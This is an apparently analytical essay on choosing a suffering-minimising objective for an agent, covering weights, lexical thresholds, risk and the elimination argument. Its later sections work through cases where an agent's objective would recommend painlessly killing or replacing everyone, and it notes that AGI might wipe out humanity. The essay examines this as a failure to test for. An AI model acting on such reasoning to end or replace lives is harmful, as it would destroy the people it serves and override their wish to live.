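Someone who decides that suffering matters more than happiness must also specify how much more. The simplest option is the finite weight *w*. In the four-person example, policy A scores 30 − 9*w* and policy B scores 9 − *w*. The scores are equal at *w* = 2.625, so the agent chooses A below that weight and B above it.

The highest-scoring policy changes again at *w* = 9, from B to D. Policy D, under which nobody suffers and nobody gains, scores 0 at every weight, and B scores less than 0 once *w* is above 9. Policy C does not have the highest score at any weight.

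| Weight | A | B | C | D | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | 8 | 2 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 12 | 7 | −2 | 0 | A |
| 2.625 | 6.375 | 6.375 | −4.5 | 0 | A or B |
| 5 | −15 | 4 | −14 | 0 | B |
| 10 | −60 | −1 | −34 | 0 | D |

At *w* = 10 the agent chooses as if happiness didn't count, but only because the gains on offer are small. If B gave the three people 11 units instead of 9, this agent would choose B again, while a strict suffering minimiser would still choose D.

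### What the weight measures

The number 2.625 depends on the size of a unit of happiness. If we measured happiness in units half as big, the gains would double and the switch would come at *w* = 5.25. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, an essay from 2013, argues that this makes finite weights incoherent. He sees no natural unit common to happiness and suffering, and can think of only two ways to put them on one scale:

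- **By moral value.** One unit of suffering then matters exactly as much as one unit of happiness by definition, so *w* can only be 1.
- **By contribution to a person's well-being.** A weight above 1 then makes sense, but the agent will reject trades that make people better off.

The second problem is the hiker's problem applied to a whole population. Even if everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, the trade scores −5 at *w* = 3, so the agent has to prevent it. Ord calls this the worse-for-everyone argument and considers it the main objection to every form of negative utilitarianism.

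Ord thinks people accept suffering in exchange for happiness all the time. They go to the gym, sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time, or sit through the end of a film while very hungry. Knutsson (2016) doubts that these are trades of suffering for happiness. Exercise prevents illness and bad sleep, and someone who leaves the film early may be annoyed all evening at not knowing how it ended, so a suffering minimiser could recommend all three. This answers the everyday examples well, but it doesn't answer the 5-for-10 trade, because Ord stipulates the amounts of suffering and happiness in that case.

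Magnus Vinding's reply, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, proposes measuring experiences by how intense they feel, a scale that Ord left out. Suffering of a given intensity might lower someone's well-being three times as much as equally intense happiness raises it. In that case, 5 units of suffering would lower each person's well-being by 15 units, and 10 units of happiness would raise it by only 10. Everyone would end up worse off, so the agent would be right to refuse.

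This makes the weight coherent but brings the view very close to traditional utilitarianism, because the weight now only describes how feelings affect well-being. Anyone who wants to give suffering moral priority beyond that must apply a further weight to well-being itself, and Ord's objection then applies again.

Vinding also points out that people might refuse a trade that a traditional utilitarian would have them accept, such as 5 units of intense suffering for 10 of intense pleasure. That is true if the utilitarian measures both by intensity. If she measures them by what each person would choose when fully informed, she never has to override anyone's choices about their own life. A designer who wants to respect such choices has good reason to set *w* = 1 on that scale.

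Ord does not object to someone who keeps *w* at 1 but still puts most of her effort into reducing suffering because she finds that easier than creating happiness. He thinks almost all traditional utilitarians would agree with her.

The usual objection to a finite weight is that enough happiness can still justify torture, however large *w* is. If a day of torture amounts to 1,000,000 units of suffering and *w* = 1,000, just over a billion pleasant afternoons at one unit each would justify it. Ord distrusts our reaction to such cases, because the suffering of a million people and that of a billion feel much the same to us. Vinding answers that we have no better reason to trust the opposite intuition, that many small goods must eventually outweigh a great evil. The size of the numbers therefore favours neither side, and the objection has to rest on what torture is like.

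### Leaving happiness out

Strong negative utilitarianism avoids this complaint by giving happiness no weight. Ord tests it by imagining a utopia full of love and joy, where nobody suffers. Something threatens to leave its people with only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes, and you alone can prevent it. Strong negative utilitarianism gives you no reason to do so, because nobody would suffer in either case.

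Vinding objects that words like "threat" and "reduce" suggest hurt and disappointment, which the example rules out. He would rather ask which of the two populations to create in an empty world, and he sees nothing clearly wrong with creating the untroubled one. But creating people raises other problems. A simpler way to remove the bias towards the status quo is to suppose that these people have always lived on muzak and potatoes, and that someone can give them the utopia without anyone losing anything. The strong view gives that person no reason to do so either, which still looks wrong unless one already believes that happiness is only relief from suffering.

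Lexical priority fixes this case, because happiness breaks the tie. It doesn't help when someone in the utopia pricks her thumb on a rose thorn. She thinks the scent of the rose was worth it, but a lexical view would require bringing everyone down to muzak and potatoes if that were the only way to prevent the pinprick. Strict exclusion has the same result. Choosing policy D over B is a small version of the same problem.

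Vinding replies that later pleasures don't reach the person as she is at the moment of pain, but the dentist example raises the same problem for this as before. His better reply is that someone who minimises frustrated preferences instead of pain can refuse to destroy the utopia, because its people want to keep what they have. However, this changes what counts as bad, and happiness then enters the sum whenever somebody wants it.

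### The threshold and the sequence argument

Most people would agree that a pinprick is too small to matter this much, so the natural next step is a lexical threshold, which reserves the absolute priority for extreme suffering. Ord's argument against it runs as follows:

1. We can arrange levels of suffering in a long series from agony down to a pinprick, so that neighbouring levels barely differ.
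2. A million people suffering at one level is only finitely many times as bad as a million suffering at the next level down.
3. So a million people in agony is only finitely many times as bad as a million pinpricks, which in turn is only finitely many times as bad as one pinprick.
4. Some amount of happiness, perhaps a happy year, outweighs one pinprick.
5. For any number, some larger amount of happiness is that many times as good as a happy year.
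6. So some amount of happiness outweighs a million people in agony.

If the series has 100 steps and each step at most doubles the badness, agony is at most 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as bad as a pinprick, which is huge but finite. Anyone who keeps the threshold has to reject one of the premises. Ord thinks this means accepting that a barely noticeable increase in intensity, or one more pinprick, can make things infinitely worse, or that at some point more happiness can't add even a tiny amount of value.

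Knutsson replies that a defender of the threshold can say that some suffering is worse than any number of milder sufferings without calling it "infinitely worse". Vinding adds that Ord assumes we can represent badness by ordinary numbers and add them up, which the defender denies.

They are right about the wording, but we can restate the argument without numbers. Take one person at any level in the series and ask whether enough people at the next level down would be worse. If the answer is yes at every step, then enough pinpricks are worse than agony. So the defender must say no at some step: one person at that level is worse than any number of people whose pain is barely milder. (She could also deny that "worse than" is transitive, but few people want to.)

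Knutsson replies that the threshold may be vague. No single hair separates people who are bald from people who aren't, and likewise no single step need mark the start of extreme suffering. This is plausible as an account of our concepts. It is less help to someone writing an objective, because an agent that has to choose between each pair of levels in turn will change its choice somewhere in the series, and the designer can only decide where.

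### A ceiling on the value of happiness

Another reply from Knutsson rejects premise 5. Suppose happiness adds less value the more of it there is, and its total value can never exceed 1 million units. Happiness could then make up for suffering with a disvalue of 500,000 but never for suffering with a disvalue of 2 million. On this view, no tiny step in the intensity of suffering has any special importance.

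A made-up formula shows the drawback of this. Suppose H units of happiness have a value of 1,000,000 × H/(H + 1,000,000). A world with 999 million units of happiness then has a value of 999,000, and adding another billion units raises it to 999,500. The extra billion is worth 500 units, so an agent would give it up to prevent 501 units of headaches.

The ceiling also does not single out extreme suffering. If milder suffering still adds up, two million pinpricks at one unit each reach the same disvalue of 2 million, and no amount of happiness can make up for them either. A defender could put a ceiling on mild suffering too. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a version in which one headache has a disvalue of 1, two have 1½, three have 1¾ and so on, so that no number of headaches reaches the 2 assigned to a death. But the tenth person's headache then counts for 1/512 as much as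 the first person's, though it hurts just as much. Smith considers this the approach's most obvious drawback.

### Gustafsson's counterexample

Many objections to negative utilitarianism have a counterpart that works against traditional utilitarianism. Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, looks for one that doesn't. The same people live equally long in both of these outcomes:

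- **Bliss:** everyone has a century of pure bliss, followed by a pinprick.
- **Torture:** one person has a century of torture, and everyone else has a century without pleasure or pain.

If the torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks and there are more than a trillion people, a suffering minimiser chooses the torture over bliss with one pinprick for each person. Using happiness to break ties doesn't change this, because the two options contain different amounts of suffering. Gustafsson points out that the bliss option seems to be in everyone's interest, and is also more equal, better for the worst off and free of torture.

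In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Vinding notes that a lexical threshold view implies choosing bliss, since no number of pinpricks is as bad as the torture. He then offers counterexamples to traditional utilitarianism. The harsher one compares two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century without pleasure or pain. In the second, one person is tortured for a century, and everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny extra pleasure. With enough people, the tiny pleasures together outweigh the one person's uncompensated torture, so a traditional utilitarian chooses the second outcome.

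That result is horrible, and arguably worse than Gustafsson's. But the two cases differ in the respect that matters most to Gustafsson. On most accounts of well-being, his suffering minimiser picks something worse for everyone, whereas in Vinding's case everyone except the torture victim comes out slightly ahead if the pleasures balance the pains. Gustafsson makes this reply to a milder version of the case, and Vinding objects that it assumes pleasure can cancel pain. Vinding cites an informal survey of 99 people in which about 45% said they wouldn't endure one minute of intense suffering for any number of happy years. So whether traditional utilitarianism faces a true counterpart to Gustafsson's case depends on whether pleasures can balance pains within one life.

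Gustafsson tests threshold views with another case. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss, and one person then has the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just too mild to count as severe. A view with a sharp threshold requires the agent to choose the second outcome, however many people there are.

Vinding suggests that the choice looks less absurd if the threshold lies between discomfort and genuine pain. He adds that nearly every theory has a sharp step somewhere, because a traditional utilitarian thinks one barely noticeable pain is worse than any number of neutral experiences. This comparison is weak because a century of nearly severe pain contains something bad to add up, while neutral experiences don't. He also answers that the threshold may be vague, but this reply has the same limits here as in the sequence argument.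 This seems to me the hardest case in the debate for defenders of a threshold, at least if they have to say where it is.

### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

The threshold may still be the least bad option if rejecting it costs more. Mogensen derives it from five premises about populations, in which each life has a single level of lifetime welfare:

1. **Completeness:** any two populations can be compared.
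2. **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then so is X as Z.
3. **Separability:** adding the same people to two populations doesn't change how they rank.
4. **Torture beats drabness:** some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
5. **Good lives are always outweighable:** adding good lives to a population makes it worse if enough lives that are not worth living come with them, however mildly bad those lives are.

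From these it follows that adding one sufficiently tortured life makes any population worse, no matter how many good lives come with it.

The proof first extends premise 4 from ten billion tortured lives to one. Suppose a single tortured life were no worse than some number of drab ones, say a thousand. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be no worse than two thousand drab ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion, which contradicts premise 4. Given completeness, one tortured life is therefore worse than any number of drab lives.

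By premise 5, adding any group of good lives along with enough drab lives is worse than adding nobody. Replacing all those drab lives with one tortured life makes things even worse. So adding any group of good lives along with one tortured life is also worse than adding nobody.

Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept the conclusion, and is more interested in what it costs to avoid it. Giving up each of the first three premises has a price:

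- **Without completeness,** the argument still shows that some number of tortured lives can't be outweighed. If the number is ten billion, that is one in a billion billion of the 10²⁸ future people in an estimate Mogensen cites.
- **Without transitivity,** both halves of the proof fail. Some philosophers do give it up, but Mogensen can't take the idea seriously.
- **Without separability,** the right choice may depend on people we can't affect. Derek Parfit's well-known complaint is that research on ancient Egypt can't be relevant to whether we should have children. (A ceiling on the value of the world's total happiness has this defect.)

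Rejecting premise 4 usually means accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that ten billion lives of unbroken agony are better than some vast number of lives that are almost worth living. Traditional utilitarians have to accept it. If a tortured life scores −1,000,000 and a drab one −1, then more than 10¹⁶ drab lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones. Saying instead that neither population is better also means giving up completeness. Even then, a future with enough tortured lives would not be at least as good as no future, however blissful the other lives were.

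Rejecting premise 5 means accepting that some lives are so good that they justify any number of lives just bad enough not to be worth living. One theory with this result gives each life two scores, one for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for trivial goods and bads. It adds up each score across people and compares the second totals only when the first are equal. A great life might score (1, 0) and a slightly bad one (0, −1). One great life and a trillion slightly bad ones then total (1, −1,000,000,000,000), which ranks above (0, 0).

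Whether premise 5 is true also affects how good the world is now. Mogensen cites an estimate of about 10,000 trillion ants alive at any one time, and many wild animals die very young, perhaps after lives that are slightly worse than nothing. Such lives could outweigh everything good in human lives by number alone if premise 5 is true, but might not if it is false.

Premise 4 is the weak point in Mogensen's argument because it is itself a lexical claim. According to premise 4, a fixed amount of agony is worse than any amount of mild badness, and the sequence argument applies to this claim just as it does to the threshold. Someone who accepts Ord's small steps has already rejected premise 4, so Mogensen's argument won't persuade her. It does challenge people who find the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion unbelievable but think enough happiness can outweigh anything.

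One might also accept the threshold on intuition alone. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, everyone's happiness depends on keeping one child in abject misery, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks we sympathise with them because what the city does to the child is wrong, which needn't mean it would be better if the city didn't exist. His reaction fades when he imagines the child in a distant country, with no link to the city's happiness except that rescuing her would destroy that happiness.

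### Can a utilitarian accept suffering that nothing offsets?

According to a recent argument, a utilitarian can add up everyone's welfare and still hold that no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering, though people often assume otherwise. Utilitarianism combines five claims: only consequences matter, the consequences that matter are changes in welfare, everyone's welfare counts equally, we should add it up, and more is better. None of them requires welfare to be a single number. The two-part scores above can also be added and ranked, and if the first part measures extreme suffering, no amount of happiness in the second part can make up for it. The claim that enough happiness can offset any suffering therefore needs an extra premise, that all welfare lies on one ordinary number line.

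I think this part of the argument is correct, but it shows only that a utilitarian may accept a threshold. To show that she should, its defenders imagine someone perfectly informed and entirely self-interested who will live through every life in the world. They argue that if this person would refuse seventy years of the worst possible torture no matter how much bliss followed, the bliss doesn't offset the torture.

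Nobody knows what such a person would say. By stipulation, she cares about pleasure and pain in exact proportion to how much they matter to her, so we can't predict her answer without first knowing whether bliss can offset torture. Ordinary people disagree about whether it can. In the survey Vinding cites, nearly half refused even a minute of intense suffering.

Defenders of this view can also soften the threshold by having the happiness needed to offset suffering rise steadily towards it, instead of jumping from a modest number to infinity. For example, if suffering of intensity *s* takes *s*/(10 − *s*) units of happiness to offset, then intensity 9 takes 9 units, 9.9 takes 99 and 9.99 takes 999, and at 10 no amount is enough. This makes the threshold less arbitrary than it first looks, but it doesn't remove the final step, since one person at 10 is still worse than any number of people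 at 9.99.

### Small chances of extreme suffering

Lexical views face a further problem when the agent doesn't know what each choice will bring. They violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, which requires that for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Suppose the best outcome is a gain of 10 units of happiness, the middle one is no change, and the worst is a day of torture, at 1,000,000 units of suffering. With *w* = 2, a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as no change when the chance of torture is 10/2,000,010, or about one in 200,000. With a lexical threshold, the gamble is worse than no change if there is any chance of torture and better if there is none, so no probability makes the two equal and the condition fails.

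One can reply that the condition is wrong. Smith notes that many people would never risk a severe harm for a minor benefit, whatever the odds, and thinks it is far from obvious that a correct theory of value must satisfy the condition. An agent can violate the condition and still have complete and transitive preferences, so violating it isn't a simple failure of logic.

The practical consequences are harder to accept. Suppose a government can choose between two programmes. One is certain to give ten million people a year of great happiness, but carries a three-in-a-billion chance that someone will suffer beyond the threshold. The other benefits no one and carries a two-in-a-billion chance of such suffering. An agent that compares expected extreme suffering first must choose the second programme. Increasing the happiness from the first programme wouldn't change the choice, because the agent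 considers happiness only if the chances are exactly equal. With a finite weight of 1,000 and suffering of 1,000,000 units, the extra one-in-a-billion chance offsets only 1,000 × 1,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 1 unit of happiness, or one pleasant afternoon.

Almost every choice changes the chance of extreme suffering by a tiny amount, so an agent with a lexical threshold would hardly ever consider anything else, including milder suffering. It would leave a million people with toothache to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of agony. This removes most of the threshold's appeal, which was that it let happiness count in ordinary cases.

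Giving extreme suffering an infinite disvalue makes matters worse. In an example from Smith, a doctor can cure a fatal disease with any of three medicines, which have a 0.2, a 0.01 and a 0.00000001 chance of killing the patient. Infinity multiplied by any of these chances is still infinity, so the three medicines tie, although the third is plainly the best. Scoring the severe outcome separately and comparing its probability first solves this problem, but tiny chances of that outcome still determine the choice.

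Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone with a lexical view has three ways to handle risk, all of them bad:

- **Tolerate no risk.** The higher consideration applies whenever its probability is above zero, so it takes over nearly every decision.
- **Tolerate any risk short of certainty.** Almost nothing is certain, so the higher consideration almost never applies.
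- **Set a limit on risk.** The higher consideration applies only above some probability, such as 1%.

What the limit permits depends on how we divide up our actions. If two acts each carry an independent 0.9% chance of torture, both are below the limit and a large enough benefit can justify either. Together they carry a chance of about 1.8%, so doing both is forbidden whatever the benefit. An agent that judges each act separately could take a hundred such risks and end up with a 60% chance of causing torture. Judging whole policies avoids this, but then almost any large institution will exceed the limit. Huemer's example is criminal justice, where any system that punishes people will almost certainly punish someone innocent.

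Smith's solution is to choose which small risks to ignore by how abnormal the bad outcome would be, instead of how improbable. If neither of two acts would lead to torture unless something abnormal happened, the same is true of doing both, so the permissions no longer conflict. But this approach has drawbacks when an outcome's abnormality doesn't match its improbability. It wouldn't be abnormal for any particular ticket to win a fair billion-ticket lottery, so an agent couldn't ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of torture that arose this way. Yet it could ignore the risk of a rare malfunction so many times that torture became likely.

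Some defenders of the threshold accept zero tolerance. They point out that taking a one-in-ten-billion chance of torture ten billion times produces, on average, one case. So if ten billion blissful lives can't justify one person's torture, one blissful life can't justify a one-in-ten-billion chance of it. The inference is hard to fault, and I take it as a reason to doubt the premise. Suppose the drive for each of 40,000 visits to the swimming lake carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash that leaves someone with agonising burns. If staying at home carries no such risk, zero tolerance requires the council to close the lake, even if every visitor knows the odds and wants to go. At *w* = 2, with the burns at 1,000,000 units, the risk counts for 80 units against 40,000 pleasant afternoons.

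## Checking whether the objective recommends ending all life

An agent can prevent suffering by removing its causes or by leaving nobody alive to suffer. An objective that counts only suffering gives both results the same score. According to the elimination argument, a theory that would approve of painlessly killing everyone must be wrong. This is the most common objection to negative utilitarianism, so anyone who writes a suffering-minimising objective needs to know whether the objection applies to it.

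### The argument in 1955 and 1958

Ingemar Hedenius arrived at the argument while asking whether life as a whole is good. Petersson (2009), in *Ingemar Hedenius moralfilosofi*, traces his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Some evils are so bad that no amount of good can make up for them. Hedenius's examples include war, extreme poverty and the death of a child under torment.
2. Such evils happen, so human life as a whole is bad, even if many individual lives are good.
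3. Anyone who can abolish a bad thing has a duty to do so, unless this worsens the balance of good and evil elsewhere.
4. Apart from people and their experiences, nothing in the universe is good or bad, so nothing else gets worse if they disappear.
5. So anyone who could kill all of humanity very quickly ought to do it.

The killing has to be quick because a slow death could cause more suffering than it prevents. Hedenius believed that life is more evil than good, but he could hardly imagine anything more unreasonable than concluding that we should end it. He didn't want to reject that conclusion by declaring life sacred, since he thought it would have been good if someone had murdered Hitler. Instead he gave up impartiality about time, arguing that we should give past suffering much less weight than present suffering. Each generation will then judge life by its own period, so he thought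 we have no right to make our own judgement final by ending life.

Giving the past less weight doesn't help, because the argument concerns the future suffering that the killing would prevent. Hedenius's appeal to the opinions of later generations helps more, but it introduces a new principle unrelated to the balance of good and evil. Petersson reports that in 1982 Hedenius simply admitted that a view he sympathised with had an absurd consequence.

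R. N. Smart's version in *Negative Utilitarianism* relies on much smaller harms. If his ruler leaves the weapon unused, the people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die naturally. Under a theory that ignores happiness, no happiness can outweigh this suffering, so a single future toothache is enough to make using the weapon a duty.

Smart applied the same reasoning to individual murders. On the negative view, a painless murder benefits the victim. The reasons against it are the grief of relatives, the loss of a breadwinner and the misery of a society without a rule against murder, and a state could manage these harms by licensing murders. But none of these harms occur when everyone dies at once, because nobody is left to grieve or go hungry. The theory therefore provides fewer reasons against killing everyone than against killing one person.

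The weapon in Smart's example destroys only the human race, and Smart claims that using it is bound to reduce suffering. That doesn't follow if animals count, because they would survive and might suffer more without us. Later versions of the argument therefore let the agent kill every sentient being on Earth.

### Death in the four-person example

Under policy D, nobody suffers and nobody gains. Suppose the agent carries out D by killing all four people painlessly. D's scores stay the same because the formulas include only happiness and suffering. A strict suffering minimiser prefers D to B, so it would kill four people to spare one of them a single unit of suffering. An agent with a finite weight would do the same if *w* is above 9.

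If painless killing is the only alternative, a weighted agent lets a group live only when the group's happiness is more than *w* times its suffering. At *w* = 1 this is the traditional utilitarian's rule, so she would also kill a group whose suffering exceeded its happiness. (An agent whose rewards are all negative has a similar reason to switch itself off, but here the agent ends other lives.)

Ajantaival (2022), who defends views on which value consists only in the absence of bad experiences, points out that on these views a world in which everyone lives without any trouble is just as ideal as an empty one. But this means that a suffering minimiser who could give the four people untroubled lives would have no reason to prefer that to killing them.

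### Turning the argument on traditional utilitarianism

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, compares five cases. In each of them someone can kill everyone, and a utilitarian theory approves.

| Case | Situation | Theory under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elimination | The agent can painlessly kill all humans or all sentient beings on Earth | Negative |
| Paradise with Suffering | The agent can painlessly kill everyone in a paradise that would otherwise contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief | Negative |
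| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | If life goes on, future suffering will exceed future happiness, and the agent can painlessly kill everyone | Traditional |
| Suboptimal Earth | The agent can kill everyone and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, so that total well-being is slightly higher | Traditional |
| Suboptimal Paradise | The agent can do the same in a paradise that contains no suffering | Traditional |

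J. J. C. Smart thought that a traditional utilitarian would destroy the world only if she were as pessimistic as Schopenhauer, who believed that sentient beings are mostly more miserable than happy. Knutsson answers that much less is enough, because only the total from now on has to be negative. He also points to animals. F. Bailey Norwood, an agricultural economist, and Sara Shields, an animal welfare specialist, rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10:

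| Animal | Norwood | Shields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caged laying hens | −8 | −7 |
| Pigs | −2 | −5 |
| Meat chickens | 3 | −8 |
| Dairy cattle | 4 | 0 |
| Beef cattle | 6 | 2 |

Shields also gave fish −7. Most of the lowest scores belong to the most numerous animals. Wild animals may fare badly too, since many species produce large numbers of young that soon die. These ratings are two people's judgments, and they differ by 11 points for meat chickens. Still, a traditional utilitarian who counts animals can't be sure total welfare is currently above zero. She may have to rely on a happier future to justify letting life continue.

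Suboptimal Earth develops an argument that Dale Jamieson described in 1984. According to this argument, a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone if equally happy people, who would not otherwise have lived, take their place. Knutsson finds that philosophers have barely mentioned this replacement argument since then, although they still cite the elimination argument against negative utilitarianism. Some even like the idea of replacement. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian, has written warmly about wiser and happier successors replacing humans, and blissful robots eventually filling the universe. He may have a peaceful, gradual change in mind, but under his theory, that is better than a massacre only if the massacre would lower total wellbeing.

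To see how replacement works in the four-person example, suppose the agent can no longer follow policies A or C but can follow a new policy, E. Under E, it painlessly kills the four people and creates four new ones, who have 12 units of happiness and 3 units of suffering in total.

| Weight | B (let them live) | D (kill them) | E (kill and replace them) | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 | E |
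| 5 | 4 | 0 | −3 | B |
| 10 | −1 | 0 | −18 | D |

The traditional utilitarian and the agent with a very high weight both kill all four people. An agent with a weight between 1.5 and 9 lets them live, but only because their replacements would suffer more than they do. If the replacements had 30 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, E would score higher than B at every weight. The agent would then replace the four people if *w* was below 30 and kill them without replacement if *w* was above 30, so no choice of weight reliably protects them.

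### What the comparison settles

Knutsson concludes that elimination arguments give no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. He expects the same result for prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. His cases support this kind of comparison, and anyone who uses Smart's objection while defending traditional utilitarianism needs to respond to them.

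But the comparison can't show that either theory is acceptable. Someone who finds all five cases monstrous can reject both theories, and Knutsson doesn't argue against doing so. A designer also gets little reassurance from learning that a rival objective would kill everyone too.

The online essay *Against Suffering-Minimization* (nathanhb, January 2026) revived the elimination argument, and commenters soon turned to Knutsson's comparison. JoA cited it to argue that world destruction is a problem for consequentialism in general. David Mathers replied that the circumstances in which a theory recommends extinction also matter. He imagined a near-utopia with a very low risk of extreme suffering, where everyone knows about the risk and wants to go on living. A theory on which nothing can outweigh that risk would require killing them all, whereas traditional utilitarianism would allow them to live.

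Knutsson anticipated a similar reply and objects that nobody has explained how to count possible situations, so it is unclear what it means for one theory to recommend killing in "fewer" of them. That is a reasonable objection to a claim about numbers, but Mathers doesn't need to make such a claim. He can point to a particular situation in which killing everyone seems especially wrong and only one of the theories requires it.

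Knutsson can point to situations of his own, in which the replacements would have more happiness and more suffering than the people they replace. If the agent can choose only between B and E, the traditional utilitarian kills the four people and the strict minimiser doesn't. However, someone who can painlessly kill and replace everyone can usually also kill them without replacing them, and the strict minimiser would do that. Only the traditional utilitarian kills if the agent can't kill them without replacing them. Knutsson thinks artificial general intelligence (AI with at least human-level ability in a wide range of areas) could create such a situation, because a system that wiped us out might go on to create vast numbers of sentient beings in space.

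Mathers added that some suffering-focused views have both problems. A view that gives happiness some weight but lets nothing outweigh extreme suffering can require both killing everyone to avoid a small risk of such suffering and replacing people with happier ones. JoA answered that traditional utilitarianism might recommend extinction in the actual world if wild invertebrates turn out to have bad lives. Mathers agreed that this makes it awkward for traditional utilitarians to reject a theory just because it recommends world destruction, but he thought their problem was smaller.

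Mathers seems to be right about that. Once there is a painless way to end all life, a strict minimiser would approve of using it to prevent even one future headache. A traditional utilitarian would approve only if total wellbeing were negative or if beings with better lives would replace those killed, and either condition might never be met. Traditional utilitarianism still isn't safe, because whether it permits everyone to live depends on an estimate.

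Knutsson's strongest defence of the negative view is that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples are putting down an injured animal, shooting someone who is about to hurt or kill members of the public, and killing in war to prevent more violence. Killing people to make room for happier ones lacks this justification. But putting down the animal ends its own pain, and the attacker is himself the threat. In Paradise with Suffering, the agent kills people who threaten nobody and want to live, perhaps to prevent one headache. The examples therefore defend ending a life of constant agony better than they defend ending everyone's life.

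Ajantaival accepts that ending an imperfect world would be best in the hypothetical case, but suspects that a bias towards leaving things as they are makes this sound worse than it is. To remove the bias, he asks us to imagine choosing, from outside the world, between creating it with all its future suffering and having an empty world instead. Refusing to create the world and ending it have the same outcome on his assumptions, so we should judge them the same way.

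Refusing to create a world is equivalent to ending one only if nothing matters except outcomes and the experiences they contain. Someone who would leave the world uncreated but wouldn't destroy it may simply care that destroying it kills people who have plans, whereas not creating it has no victims. The test shows what follows from Ajantaival's assumptions, but one can still reject them.

He also has a counterexample to traditional utilitarianism. A population could either live forever in untroubled contentment, without pain or pleasure, or have a very long period of intense bliss that ends with everyone dying in agony. If there is enough bliss, the traditional utilitarian must choose the second option. This is a good reason to doubt traditional utilitarianism, but it doesn't make Elimination any more acceptable.

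### Replies that change only the advice

Some people reply that a suffering minimiser would never in fact decide to kill everyone. One way to test whether such a reply changes the theory itself is to assume that the method of killing is certain to work, that life will never return and that nobody is left to resist. If the reply no longer applies under these assumptions, it changes only what the theory recommends in practice.

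**Uncertainty about an empty Earth.** If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals that suffer, and nobody to help them. If every sentient being on Earth died, life that suffers could evolve again, or another civilisation could settle the parts of space that we would have reached. But our extinction would also stop us from spreading suffering beyond Earth. Suppose our future would contain 100 units of suffering, and that if we died out, there would be a one-half chance of another civilisation taking our place and causing 250 units. Extinction would then lead to an expected 125 units, so the minimiser would keep us alive. If the other civilisation would cause 150 units instead, the expected total would be 75, and the minimiser would choose extinction.

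Nobody can estimate these quantities with much confidence, which is a good reason not to act on the estimates. Ajantaival adds that a civilisation able to end all suffering on Earth could probably do more good by preventing suffering elsewhere. Knutsson thinks a suffering minimiser should be especially wary of using artificial general intelligence to kill everyone, because this might lead to far more suffering in space. He thinks killing everyone is about as likely to one day be the best option for a negative utilitarian as killing and replacing everyone is for a traditional utilitarian. But these considerations would no longer protect us if the estimates showed that killing everyone would minimise suffering.

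**Cooperation.** Most people want humanity to survive, and a group that worked against this would make enemies of nearly everyone. Ajantaival compares it to a small group that tries to shut down factory farms by force, which would probably fail and turn powerful people against its cause. Almost everyone wants to avoid the worst possible futures, so a suffering minimiser can achieve more by working with others to prevent them. He also suspects that the idea of ending *all* suffering on Earth appeals to a known bias towards helping a larger share of a group over helping more people. In an experiment he cites, people preferred helping 225 out of 300 people to helping 230 out of 920, although most agreed on reflection that the larger number should count for more.

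This is sensible advice for almost anyone alive today, but it is less useful in the case of Smart's ruler, whose weapon lets him act without anyone's cooperation.

Knutsson describes a further argument that doesn't depend on retaliation. In a very large universe, other agents may reason much as we do. An agent that kills everyone on its planet to serve its own values should then think it more likely that similar agents elsewhere are serving theirs in ways it would deplore. With enough such agents, that added risk could outweigh whatever the killing achieves. The argument helps traditional and negative utilitarians equally, but it relies on a disputed decision theory and on agents whose existence nobody can check.

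**Indirect reasoning.** Utilitarians often say that people do more good by following firm rules and developing good character than by calculating the results of each act. Ajantaival recommends that suffering minimisers treat nonviolence as "pragmatically absolute", partly because weakening it could lead to enormous suffering. Someone firmly committed to not killing wouldn't use a weapon that would end all life, even if her theory implied that using it was right.

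Knutsson raises three problems with relying on this:

- The criterion of rightness stays the same, so killing everyone could still be the right act.
- The best character to have depends on who you are. If vast amounts of well-being were at stake, it might be best for a president or dictator to be prepared to kill.
- If the theory ever tells people to calculate, it should do so when the stakes are as high as they are here.

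These are good objections, and they apply to both theories. A rule that people follow only because it usually reduces suffering gives them no reason to follow it when it doesn't.

### Replies that change the theory

If each early death carries a penalty of 1 unit, policy D scores −4 and policy B scores −1, so the suffering minimiser lets the four people live. The same penalty can stop it from killing the inhabitants of a paradise to prevent a headache.

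A penalty for early death is less effective at ruling out killing everyone when the future is long. Suppose the penalty is 1,000,000 units per death, as much as a day of torture in the earlier examples. Killing eight billion people then adds 8 × 10¹⁵ units. If each future person would suffer 10,000 units over a lifetime, the suffering of more than 800 billion future people would exceed that total. Some of those people would also die early, and killing everyone now would prevent their deaths too. The penalty therefore adds to both sides of the comparison, and with enough future people it favours elimination. A designer could avoid this by penalising only the deaths of people who already exist, but then later people's deaths would count for nothing.

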